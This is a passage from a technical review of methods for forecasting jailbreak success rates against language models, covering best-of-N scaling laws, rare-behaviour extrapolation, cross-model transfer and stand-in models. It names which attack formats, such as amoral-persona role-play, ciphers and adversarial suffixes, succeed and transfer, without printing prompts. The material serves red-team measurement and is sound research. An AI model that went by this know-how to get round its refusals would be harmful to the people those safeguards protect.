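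The overall success rate rises slowly because some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Suppose half the requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%. After 100 attempts, nearly all the easy requests have worked at least once but only about 10% of the hard ones have, so the overall rate is 55%. If every request instead succeeded on about 5% of attempts, which is the average here, the rate would be over 99%.

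Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecast on this idea. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A tester makes $n$ attempts at each request and counts the successes. A fitting procedure then finds the Beta distribution that makes those counts most likely. One of its two parameters, $\alpha$, describes how common the very hard requests are, and the forecast for a larger number of attempts is

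$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If 60% of requests have worked after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is $1-0.4\times 0.1^{0.4}$, or 84%. When the success rate is close to 100%, this formula and the power law give nearly the same forecast.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, they forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true one, had an average error of 12.04 points. It goes wrong on requests that fail all 100 attempts, because it puts their chance of success at zero. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 37% chance of failing all 100, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000.

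These forecasts can also change which attack looks most dangerous, compared with testing each request once. On GPT-4.1-mini, repeated random variation was less successful at the first attempt than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but it was ahead by the fifteenth. At 1,000 attempts, random variation had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the suffix model.

All of this measures whether an attack works at least once, not whether a prompt works reliably. When Hughes and colleagues reused prompts that had succeeded, only about 20% of the new responses were harmful. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the measured success rate can fall sharply when a prompt has to pass ten repeat evaluations instead of one. Forecasts made under those two rules aren't comparable, even for the same attack on the same model.

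### Where the power law breaks down

In Feng and colleagues' formula, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of requests for which every attempt has failed by the same factor. Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that this factor grows with the number of attempts. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the local exponent, which would be constant under a true power law, rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. With a stricter judge, it rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

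Biroli explains this with a model borrowed from physics, in which a harmful response has to get over a barrier. Every request has its own baseline barrier, and each random variation adds a further barrier of random height. Five numbers describe a language model under a given kind of variation: the average and spread of the baseline barriers, the average and spread of the requests' susceptibility to variation, and the correlation between the two. For one response per variation, these reduce to a single effective barrier for each request,

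$$E=-\log p,$$

where $p$ is the request's average chance of success per attempt. A barrier of 3 means a chance of about 5%, and a barrier of 7 about 0.1%.

The effective barriers roughly follow a bell curve across requests, so extremely hard requests are rarer than the Beta distribution implies, and the attack runs out of them sooner. Forecasts from a fixed exponent would therefore be too low. This fits the earlier results, in which Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low where success was high, and nine of Feng and colleagues' twelve were too low, though mostly by only a point or two.

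Biroli fitted each method to the first 100 attempts on two Qwen models and forecast the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts. Under the stricter judge, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.07 for the barrier model, 1.5 to 1.7 for the Beta method, and 1.6 to 2.6 for the power law. These forecasts extrapolate up to a hundredfold, while the original studies extrapolated only tenfold, a range over which a slowly bending curve can look straight. The power law is still adequate for forecasting one order of magnitude ahead, especially when the tester only needs an answer within about five percentage points.

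A different kind of breakdown happens near the end of the curve, where success can appear to switch from slow, polynomial growth to exponential growth. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) reported in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adversarial prompt injection can cause such a switch. Biroli argues that it can also appear simply because the list of requests tested is limited. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly every request, the remaining failures come from the single hardest one, and the chance of repeated failure on one request falls exponentially as attempts increase. In Biroli's data, the switch came later when the list was longer, as this explanation predicts. None of Biroli's runs included prompt injection, though, so Halder and colleagues may also have found a real effect.

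The judge affects where this switch appears. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it came at about 110 attempts under the lenient judge and, by the barrier model's estimate, at about 20,000 under the stricter one. Biroli labelled 500 responses by hand and estimated that 14% of the lenient judge's positive labels were right, compared with 79% of the stricter judge's. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of 97 responses that only the lenient judge had flagged were harmful.

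False alarms are especially damaging when a forecast covers thousands of attempts. The lenient judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses to those hardest requests. At that rate, a request that never works has a 99% chance of appearing to work within 330 attempts. Hughes and colleagues avoided much of this problem by manually reviewing every response their judge flagged.

It's also unclear whether success always keeps rising towards 100%, as the power law implies. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four types of attack by the computing resources they use and proposes a saturating exponential, a curve that levels off. A power law and a saturating exponential can agree over the range a tester has measured but differ considerably beyond it.

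None of these methods can forecast how well an untried format will work, because their inputs are the outcomes of attempts in that format. Numbers fitted to one kind of variation also don't apply to another. Biroli compared random changes to the text with random noise added inside the model, choosing strengths that gave fairly similar success rates. The average barriers still differed, at 4.27 for the text changes and 5.02 for the noise, which correspond to typical success rates of 1.4% and 0.7% per attempt. Biroli did not test variations that alter a prompt's meaning, and role-play or verse changes a prompt far more than random noise does.

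The methods are more useful once a tester has a small sample from the new format. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, ten attempts per request were enough to forecast a 93.1% success rate at 50 attempts, and the actual rate was 93.3%.

### More queries of the same kind

A test might contain a thousand queries, while a deployed model may receive billions, including some that are much more effective than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast how effective the worst of these will be. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a query fails once, a tester who samples only that response can't tell whether its elicitation probability is zero or 5%.

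Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. In a test of 1,000 queries, $Q(100)$ is roughly the tenth-highest value and $Q(1{,}000)$ roughly the highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare events, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)=An^{-B}.$$

This has the same form as the power law for attempts, but $n$ counts different queries, and $Q$ describes one very effective query rather than an average over a list. In the invented example below, logarithms are to base 10. The first two rows come from a test, in which multiplying the number of queries by ten reduces $-\log Q$ by a third, from 3 to 2. The last two rows assume that each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third.

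| Queries | $-\log_{10} Q$ | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 5% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% (forecast) |

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the highest values should follow. From the fitted line they forecast the worst query's elicitation probability, the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful response overall. If $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$ and the model answers each query once, that last chance is

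$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

The chance that at least one query succeeds can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of success, it is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed, on two Claude models and their versions without safety training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

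Despite those figures, some forecasts were very far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the most effective ones, was off by a factor of about 250. It was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method. A low forecast is the more dangerous mistake because it makes a model look safer than it is.

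In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful answer, which is quick but requires access to the model's output probabilities. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability of eliciting the keyword were off by 17 percentage points on average, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in three out of four cases. This method is closer to what an outside tester could do, but it took at least a million responses.

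Later work has tried to estimate the individual probabilities with less compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a sampling method that works on the model's activations and suggests using its results in Jones and colleagues' forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead tries to train models so that forecasts of their worst failures become more accurate.

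The method can help a tester decide which source of attack prompts to spend more on. Jones and colleagues forecast whether the most effective prompt would come from a set written by a cheap model or a smaller set written by an expensive one. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. A tester could compare two formats in the same way, but would need a few hundred prompts in each.

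The method also assumes that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is a bigger problem for new formats. Suppose one query in 100,000 uses a cipher that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including it, so its ten most effective queries will probably all be in other formats. Extending their trend gives no information about the cipher. But in a deployment with 100,000 queries, there is a 63% chance that someone will use it.

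*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models severely waste computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the model and with the distribution of prompts. Harmful compliance is a different behaviour, but estimating how often it occurs poses the same statistical problem.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Jones et al., 2026) forecasts risk for unseen queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries whose probability of a harmful response is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has a probability above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. The test used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases of each, with 30% in the evaluation set and the rest treated as a deployment. The unseen queries were therefore the same kind as those in the evaluation set, not a new format. The forecast also doesn't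 account for attackers who adapt to the model's responses.

### A new model among known ones

A tester with a new model may already have full test results for many others. Helm and colleagues use those results to estimate how susceptible the new model is to jailbreaks. They collected responses from 82 models from 24 providers to 2,622 prompts from a jailbreak benchmark, and had complete enough data to score 79 of the models.

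The method needs the new model's responses to a few prompts and the other models' responses to the same prompts. A separate text-embedding model turns each response into a vector, so that responses with similar content get similar vectors. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{ij}$ is the average vector for model $i$'s responses to prompt $j$, the distance between models $i$ and $k$ over $m$ prompts is

$$D_{ik}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}_{ij}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_{kj}\rVert^{2}}.$$

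For example, if two models' vectors are 3 units apart on one prompt and 4 apart on another, the distance is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2}$, or about 3.5. A standard procedure places all the models on a map, usually with eight dimensions, that preserves these distances as well as possible. Helm and colleagues call this arrangement the models' behavioural geometry. They then predict the new model's overall success rate from its position, in one experiment by averaging the rates of its five nearest neighbours. (Researchers can also compare models by their activations.)

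The approach helps most when the tester can run very few queries. With five prompts, counting successes can only give 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, and if the true rate is 50%, the typical error is about 22 percentage points. The map adds information because it uses the content of the responses, not just whether the model complied. When Helm and colleagues combined the map's estimate with direct counting, they gave counting a weight of 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50.

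The predictor was repeatedly trained on 50 models, then used to identify which of the other 29 belonged to the most susceptible quarter of all 79. It was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a predictor finds most of the susceptible models with few false alarms. Guessing would score about 0.25. The combined method scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50, so a tester could do a first screening with at most about 2% of the full benchmark.

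The prompts used to place a model on the map don't have to be harmful. Helm and colleagues built a separate map from each category of prompt, and the map from non-harmful prompts predicted success rates about as well as the map from a typical harmful category. They suggest that the map captures a general style of behaviour rather than weaknesses on particular subjects. One plausible reason is that models with similar training data and refusal training also answer ordinary questions in similar ways. The non-harmful prompts came from the same jailbreak benchmark as the harmful ones, so the result may not hold for everyday questions.

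The map also has to compete with simpler statistics. Helm and colleagues compared it with a Rasch model, which psychologists developed for scoring tests. It gives each language model a susceptibility $\theta_i$ and each prompt a difficulty $d_j$, and estimates the chance that the model complies as

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ complies with prompt } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-d_j)}}.$$

Each prompt's difficulty is estimated from models that have results for every prompt. A model that complies with two out of five prompts that most models refuse therefore seems more susceptible than one that complies with two out of five that most models answer.

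With ten or more prompts, the Rasch model was more accurate than the map alone. But they use different information, since the Rasch model uses which prompts worked and the map uses what the responses contained. With five prompts, combining both with direct counting gave an average error of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone. The combination was the most accurate of the methods that query the new model, whatever the number of prompts.

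An error of about 11 points is small enough for sorting a varied group of models but too large for the strongest recent ones. The method couldn't distinguish a rate of 5% from the fractions of a percent that Franco measured for fixed formats. The main results also rely on keyword matching, which can greatly overstate success. A language-model judge gave lower rates but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, so the rankings are more reliable than the rates.

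The method also works for different configurations of one model. Helm and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 system prompts (standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message), and the success rate of attacks ranged from 22% to 80%. The method identified the most susceptible configurations with a score of 0.73 after ten prompts and 0.86 after 50. This may be its most practical use, since developers change system prompts much more often than they release new models.

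The method predicts a new model's success rate from other models' rates on the same prompts, so it lacks its most important input when nobody has tried the format on any model. A tester could try the format on some of the older models, but the forecast would then depend on how well jailbreaks transfer between models. Testers also can't identify the most dangerous format from an overall success rate. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, even models that differed only in their random seed usually had different best templates.

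### The capability gap

Some attacks use one language model to write jailbreaks for another, so their success also depends on the attacking model. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models, using attacks that imitate human testers. It analyses these attacks by the capability gap between attacker and target, and warns that traditional prompt engineering may stop working once targets become more capable than their testers.

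A forecaster could record how often attacks succeeded between pairs of models with known benchmark scores, then look up the success rate that matches the gap in scores for a new pair. Suppose attacks succeeded 60% of the time when the attacker scored 20 points higher than the target, 30% when the scores were equal and 10% when the target scored 20 points higher. For a new target that scores 20 points higher than the available attacker, the forecaster could predict a 10% success rate without sending the target any harmful prompts.

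Such a forecast could be wrong about a particular model because two equally capable models can have very different safety training. The capability gap also suggests that a test with a fixed attacker becomes outdated as targets become more capable. The attacker may succeed less often, and a developer could mistake this for better safety training.

This kind of forecast doesn't depend on a fixed list of formats, because the attacking model writes its own prompts. But it covers only the kinds of prompts the tested attackers tended to write. A new attack method could have a quite different success rate at the same gap between attacker and target. An attacker trained against one particular target could too, and may be far more effective than its benchmark score suggests. A tester would have to run the new attack on several targets to find out.

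## Evidence from other models and other training runs

A format that is new to one model may already have been tested on others. Testers have tried dozens of formats on open-weight models, and reusing those results would take much less work than starting again. But results from another model help only if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts, and two recent studies seem to have conflicting findings on how often that happens.

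### Similar models share more weaknesses

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined 313 harmful requests with 33 kinds of attack, sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model, and used a language model to judge the roughly two million responses. Jailbreaks transferred better between models that had similar activations on harmless prompts. Jailbreaks that were stronger on the original model also transferred better.

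To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model about 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activation at the last token, at a layer in the middle or later part of the network. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models are similar if most prompts have the same neighbours in both. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of prompt $i$ in models A and B, the similarity over $n$ prompts is

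$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Here is an invented example with five prompts and two neighbours each:

| Prompt | Neighbours in model A | Neighbours in model B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | cake, poem | cake, tax | 1/2 |
| Cake recipe | bread, poem | bread, poem | 2/2 |
| Tax form | rent, bread | rent, poem | 1/2 |
| Rental contract | tax, poem | tax, poem | 2/2 |
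| Birthday poem | cake, bread | cake, rent | 1/2 |

The shares add up to 3.5, so the similarity is 3.5/5, or 0.7. With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance. Real pairs rarely scored above 0.5.

This method compares lists of neighbours, so it works even when two models have activations of different lengths or split text into tokens differently. However, it needs access to activations, unlike Helm and colleagues' behavioural geometry, which compares responses.

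In a talk about the study, its lead author, Angell (2026), called the link between similarity and transfer a loose correlation. No pair of highly similar models had low transfer, and the correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Models from the same family were usually more similar to each other, as one would expect if they share training data or if one was trained on the other's outputs.

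An audience member pointed out that a model before and after refusal training could have nearly identical activations on harmless prompts, and so a high similarity score, even though only the later version would refuse harmful requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples are possible, but argued that finding a correlation with harmless prompts alone makes the result more striking. Forecasters still can't use a high similarity score to rule out a difference in safety training.

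The strength of a jailbreak on the source model matters partly because one success can be luck. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge gave at least one of the ten responses the lowest possible score and at least one the highest. A prompt that works nine times out of ten on the source model is therefore much better evidence than one that has worked once. Angell now thinks that even ten responses per prompt are far too few, because they miss rare failures.

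### Making two models more alike

The correlation could have another cause, such as similar safety training within a family. To test whether similarity itself affects transfer, the researchers used distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the answers of another (the teacher). They did this for three pairs of models, with the student and teacher in each pair coming from different families. The teacher's answers were all to ordinary instructions. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, about one for every ten ordinary answers, because students trained without refusals stopped refusing altogether.

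Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off. For Qwen 2.5 14B, trained on answers from the largest Gemma 2 model, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs. Distillation within the Llama family barely changed similarity.

The researchers then selected the jailbreaks that were strong on the student and measured how well they worked on the teacher:

$$T_\tau=\frac{1}{|A_\tau|}\sum_{p\in A_\tau}\text{success on teacher}(p).$$

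Here $A_\tau$ is the set of jailbreaks with an average score of at least $\tau$ on the student. Transfer rose for all three pairs at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Transfer of suffixes found by automated search on the student also rose, by a small amount for the smallest pair and by roughly half or more for the larger ones.

This is decent evidence that similarity is part of the cause, though it comes from only three pairs and one training setup. The transfer rate can also rise without any jailbreak becoming more effective, if the student learns to refuse formats that don't work on the teacher. For example, one role-play format, in which the model plays an amoral character, had an average score of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but was weak on Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen began to refuse it after training on Llama's ordinary answers. Suppose ten formats are strong on a student and six of them work on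 the teacher, for a transfer rate of 60%. If the student learns to refuse one of the other four, the rate rises to 6/9, or 67%.

That kind of increase helps a forecaster more than an attacker, because it brings the student's record closer to the teacher's but does little for an attacker beyond reducing wasted attempts.

### Why persona formats transferred better than ciphers

Persona-style formats transferred far more often than ciphers. The study's broad "persona" category includes prompts that another model has rewritten to give the request a respectable purpose or an expert's endorsement. According to the study, natural-language attacks transfer more often because they exploit something that many models represent in similar ways, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models.

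Angell explained more specifically that ciphers fail because they can hide the request too well. In one example, a model that received a request with the vowels removed worked out the general topic but gave a harmless answer. Persona formats leave the meaning readable and exploit what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives.

Angell suspects that different kinds of attack work through different mechanisms. Suffixes seem to work mainly by suppressing the refusal direction, which fits the suffix statistics of Ball, Hasrati and colleagues. This suppression may not explain why personas work.

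At least part of the difference also has a simpler explanation. Persona formats were the most successful attacks overall, and a format that works on most models will appear to transfer well even if the models have nothing in common. Suppose a persona format works on 12 of 20 models and a cipher works on 2. Given one model where the persona format works, it also works on 11 of the other 19 (58%), while the same calculation for the cipher gives 1 of 19 (5%). But given a model where the persona format fails, it works on 12 of the other 19 (63%). In this example, the result on one model doesn't help predict the result on another, and the only useful information is the overall success rate of 12 out of 20.

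A total like that is still a reasonable basis for a first forecast, especially if the format has been tested on many models. But a format's broad category is a poor substitute for its own record. The role-play with the amoral character belongs to the persona family, yet by Angell's estimate it worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models.

When a cipher jailbreak fails on an older model, that is only weak evidence that a more capable model is safe from it, because the more capable model may be able to decode the text. GPT-4, for example, could decode ciphers that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not.

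### Attacks on inputs and attacks on activations

Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, but two research groups reported in 2024 that image jailbreaks did not transfer between models that accept both images and text. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to where the attack acts. An attack on the input can transfer because every model receives the same input, while an attack on a model's internal representation generally can't because each model arranges its activations differently.

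They prove this for a simple case. Let a network turn an input $x$ into an activation $\phi(x)$ and compute its output as $f(x)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights. Now take a second network that computes the same outputs from differently arranged activations:

$$\tilde{\phi}(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{w}}=Q^{T}\mathbf{w}.$$

The matrix $Q$ could be a rotation. It cancels out when the second network computes its output, so any change to the input has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ directly to the activations, the output changes by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ in the first network and by $\mathbf{w}\cdot(Q\boldsymbol{\delta})$ in the second.

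Suppose $\mathbf{w}=(4,3)$ and the attacker can add a vector of length 1. The best choice is $\boldsymbol{\delta}=(0.8,0.6)$, which raises the first network's output by 5. If $Q$ is a quarter turn, then $Q\boldsymbol{\delta}=(-0.6,0.8)$, and the second network's output changes by $4\times(-0.6)+3\times0.8=0$.

Real activations have far more entries, so accidental transfer is less likely. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the effect on the second network, as a share of the effect on the first, averages zero and is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ in size. With 4,096 entries, the typical size is 1/64, or 1.6%, and the effect is in the wrong direction half the time. The chance that it reaches 10% in either direction is less than three in a billion.

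Experiments on real models mostly agreed with this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to the images fooled the other classifiers about as often as the classifiers they were designed for, or slightly less often. Changes to internal activations mostly failed to transfer. Changes at the first layer were a partial exception, perhaps because the classifiers' activations haven't diverged much by then.

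Researchers optimised 80 vectors that enter a language model directly in place of tokens. These vectors often jailbroke the model they were made for but had almost no effect on most other models, except where the two models' representations were closely aligned. A 2026 version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that aligning two models' representations restored transfer, both for these attacks and for image jailbreaks. Image jailbreaks behave like attacks on activations because each model converts images into vectors in its own way.

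Jailbreak formats all attack a model's input, so results on one model can in principle carry over to another. The proof guarantees this only for networks that compute the same function, which different language models don't. When Gupta and colleagues developed text suffixes against two vision-language models and tried them on 14 others, a single suffix's success rate could range from 0% on one model to 100% on another. Transfer seemed stronger between models built on the same underlying language model.

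The same mathematics limits internal measures. A refusal direction or a probe's weights are vectors in one model's activation space, so copying them unchanged into another model should work about as badly as copying $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. A tester has to refit them or estimate how the two spaces correspond. Chang and colleagues cite work that used a rotation to transfer refusal to other architectures, and this rotation serves much the same purpose as $Q$.

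### Small models as stand-ins

A small model costs little to run, so testers might want to try new formats on one instead of on a large model. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) used small models for a related purpose, screening prompts before they reach a large model. They produced 30,000 prompts with three automated attacks on three large models, then tried them on six small models with 125 million to one billion parameters.

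In this filter, a small model writes 20 draft answers to each incoming prompt. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, then evaluates each draft together with the prompt. If it labels at least four of the 20 drafts unsafe (more than 15%), the filter blocks the prompt. Refusals by the small model also count as a warning sign.

The filter reduced the rate of missed attacks by 32.4% on average across two of the attack methods, compared with Llama Guard 2 given only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for automatically generated suffixes but under 8% for the other method, which produces more fluent text. Both systems accepted 98% of ordinary prompts. The filter took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while a classifier that ran only after the large model had finished its answer took more than five minutes in the slowest case.

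These results show that small models can help to detect attacks. Cai and colleagues compared attack prompts with ordinary questions, for which the small models almost never wrote unsafe drafts. Forecasting requires separating the attacks that succeed on the large model from those that fail, and they didn't test whether the share of unsafe drafts does this. It may not, since the two small models they chose for the filter have only 125 and 135 million parameters and probably refuse very little. They might write unsafe drafts for a jailbreak that the large model would easily resist.

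Writing as many as 35 drafts instead of one left the measured transfer rate roughly stable, and in some cases lowered it.

A cipher would be an even harder case, because a model this small probably couldn't decode it and would write harmless drafts. A good stand-in for forecasting should understand the format and refuse roughly what the large model refuses. The distillation results suggest that training an open model on the target's ordinary answers could bring it closer to the target, but three pairs are too few to rely on.

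### The same recipe, trained again

The closest stand-in for a model seems to be a second model built in the same way. Chang and colleagues tested how well such a stand-in works. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then made two versions of each of these 75 models by applying the same post-training, including the refusal training, with the examples in two different orders. This produced 150 models with one billion parameters each.

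They sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, over nine million responses in total. For each model and prompt, they recorded the share of responses that were not refusals, leaving out incoherent ones. They then correlated these shares between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares on one model perfectly predict those on the other, up to a fixed scale and offset.

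Chance alone keeps the measured correlation below 1, even for identical models, because 20 responses give only a rough estimate for each prompt. Chang and colleagues corrected for this by first measuring how well each model agrees with itself. They split its responses into two sets of ten and correlated the two sets. If that correlation is $h$, the reliability of all 20 responses is

$$\rho=\frac{2h}{1+h},$$

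and the corrected correlation between models $a$ and $b$ is

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}}.$$

For example, if the two halves correlate at 0.82 in each model, the reliability is about 0.90. A measured correlation of 0.72 between the models then becomes 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. The correction removes noise from sampling but not errors by the judge.

The table gives the main results. A "reliable" prompt is one that avoids refusal at least nine times in ten. For the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, the fourth column compares how often they worked on the other. The last column covers cases where one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model but lost to it on the other.

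| Pair of models | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompts that stay reliable | Relative success of top tenth | Leads reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, new post-training seed | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Same data, new pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% | 25.3% |
| Different data | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% | 26.6% |

Changing only the pretraining run produces most of the disagreement, and changing the data as well adds little. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 datasets. The template with the highest success rate was the same within 67% of pairs from one pretraining run, compared with the 27% mentioned earlier for pairs from different runs on the same data.

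Even training again with the same seed doesn't reproduce the model. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and data order. The correlation between models from these repeats was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset than to the 0.985 for copies of a single run. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow over a long run. In a shorter experiment, the weights already differed after the first training step. Knowing a model's data, code and seed therefore doesn't tell a tester which jailbreaks will work on it.

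All the models tended to refuse the plainest requests and answer under the strongest templates, which raises every correlation and makes some of the agreement between runs less useful than it looks. For 1,212 of the prompts, the researchers could estimate the average effect of each template and each request and subtract both, leaving the effect of particular combinations. The difference in correlation between models that shared a pretraining run and models that didn't then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. So a forecast for a specific request in a specific template carries over to another pretraining run less well than a forecast for the template's average.

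### How far to trust these numbers

The automated judge missed many refusals. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% by its labels and 27.8% after a correction based on a human audit. Nearly half of the reported successes were therefore probably refusals. Some of the rest may have been unhelpful answers, since the judge tested only for refusal.

An error like this could exaggerate the main finding. Models that share a pretraining run give very similar responses, so the judge would make the same mistakes on both. To check, two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels. By their labels, the correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a pretraining run than for models that didn't (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same responses. The effect seems to be real but may be somewhat smaller than the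 main results imply.

The figures for the best template are less reliable because each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so a few lucky responses could change which one came first. Sampling noise and the new post-training seed changed the best template in a third of pairs from the same pretraining run, so the fall from 67% to 27% is better evidence of a new pretraining run's effect than the 27% alone.

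Model size is a bigger limitation. The comparison requires several complete pretraining runs, which were available only up to one billion parameters. On one dataset, the correlation between different runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at one billion. These figures give little reason to expect the effect to disappear at slightly larger sizes, but today's strongest models are far larger. Angell observed that similarity and transfer are more tightly linked in larger models, which leaves open the possibility that large training runs end up more alike.

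The models also all came from one family and had the same post-training method. Replacing the safety examples with different public data barely changed the effect (0.178 compared with 0.175), so it doesn't depend on one set of refusals. But both models in each comparison had learned from the same safety data. Results could differ much more between models from different companies, which are trained on different safety data.

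### Success rates carry over better than rankings

The two studies are compatible, because they measure different things. The study of 20 models asks whether jailbreaks that are strong on one model tend to work on another. In Chang and colleagues' data they do, since the most effective tenth of prompts worked 93% as often after a new pretraining run. What often changes is which of the strong formats comes first. An invented example shows how both can be true:

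| Template | Success on run 1 | Success on run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 71% |
| B | 76% | 80% |
| C | 70% | 75% |
| D | 15% | 9% |
| E | 5% | 12% |

The average success rate is almost the same on both runs (49.6% and 49.4%), and the correlation is 0.98, but template A falls from first place to third. Someone could use run 1 to forecast correctly that A, B and C would work on run 2 and that D and E mostly wouldn't, but not to choose the most dangerous template.

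The real overall rates were also fairly stable. One model's average typically differed from its dataset's long-run average by about 3.4 percentage points on the judge's scale. That error is small enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but the datasets' averages differed from each other by about as much, so comparing one model from each dataset put two datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Averaging over three pretraining runs reduced the typical error to 2.0 points.

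This stability applies to models with the same kind of safety training. Even the overall rate for a format can be completely different between developers, as it was for verse in Bisconti and colleagues' tests. A record from a single unrelated model is therefore weak evidence, and a forecaster should prefer records from several models whose safety training resembles the target's.

A tester with such a record can use it to shortlist formats, but should try several of them on the new model, not just the one that worked best before. Large differences are more reliable. When one template led another by more than 20 points, a new pretraining run reversed their order only 8.9% of the time, and a new post-training seed almost never did.

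The most useful record is one from an earlier version built on the same pretraining run. Outsiders often don't know whether two versions share a run, but jailbreak results can help them find out. Chang and colleagues matched models by their non-refusal rates on each prompt and identified the right pretraining run among 75 every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were still right 98% of the time. A tester could run 50 old jailbreak prompts on both versions and reuse the rest of the record if the results match closely. So far this has worked only when post-training differed only in its random seed, so a developer who has changed the refusal training will probably need to test again.

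## Internal and behavioural tests compared

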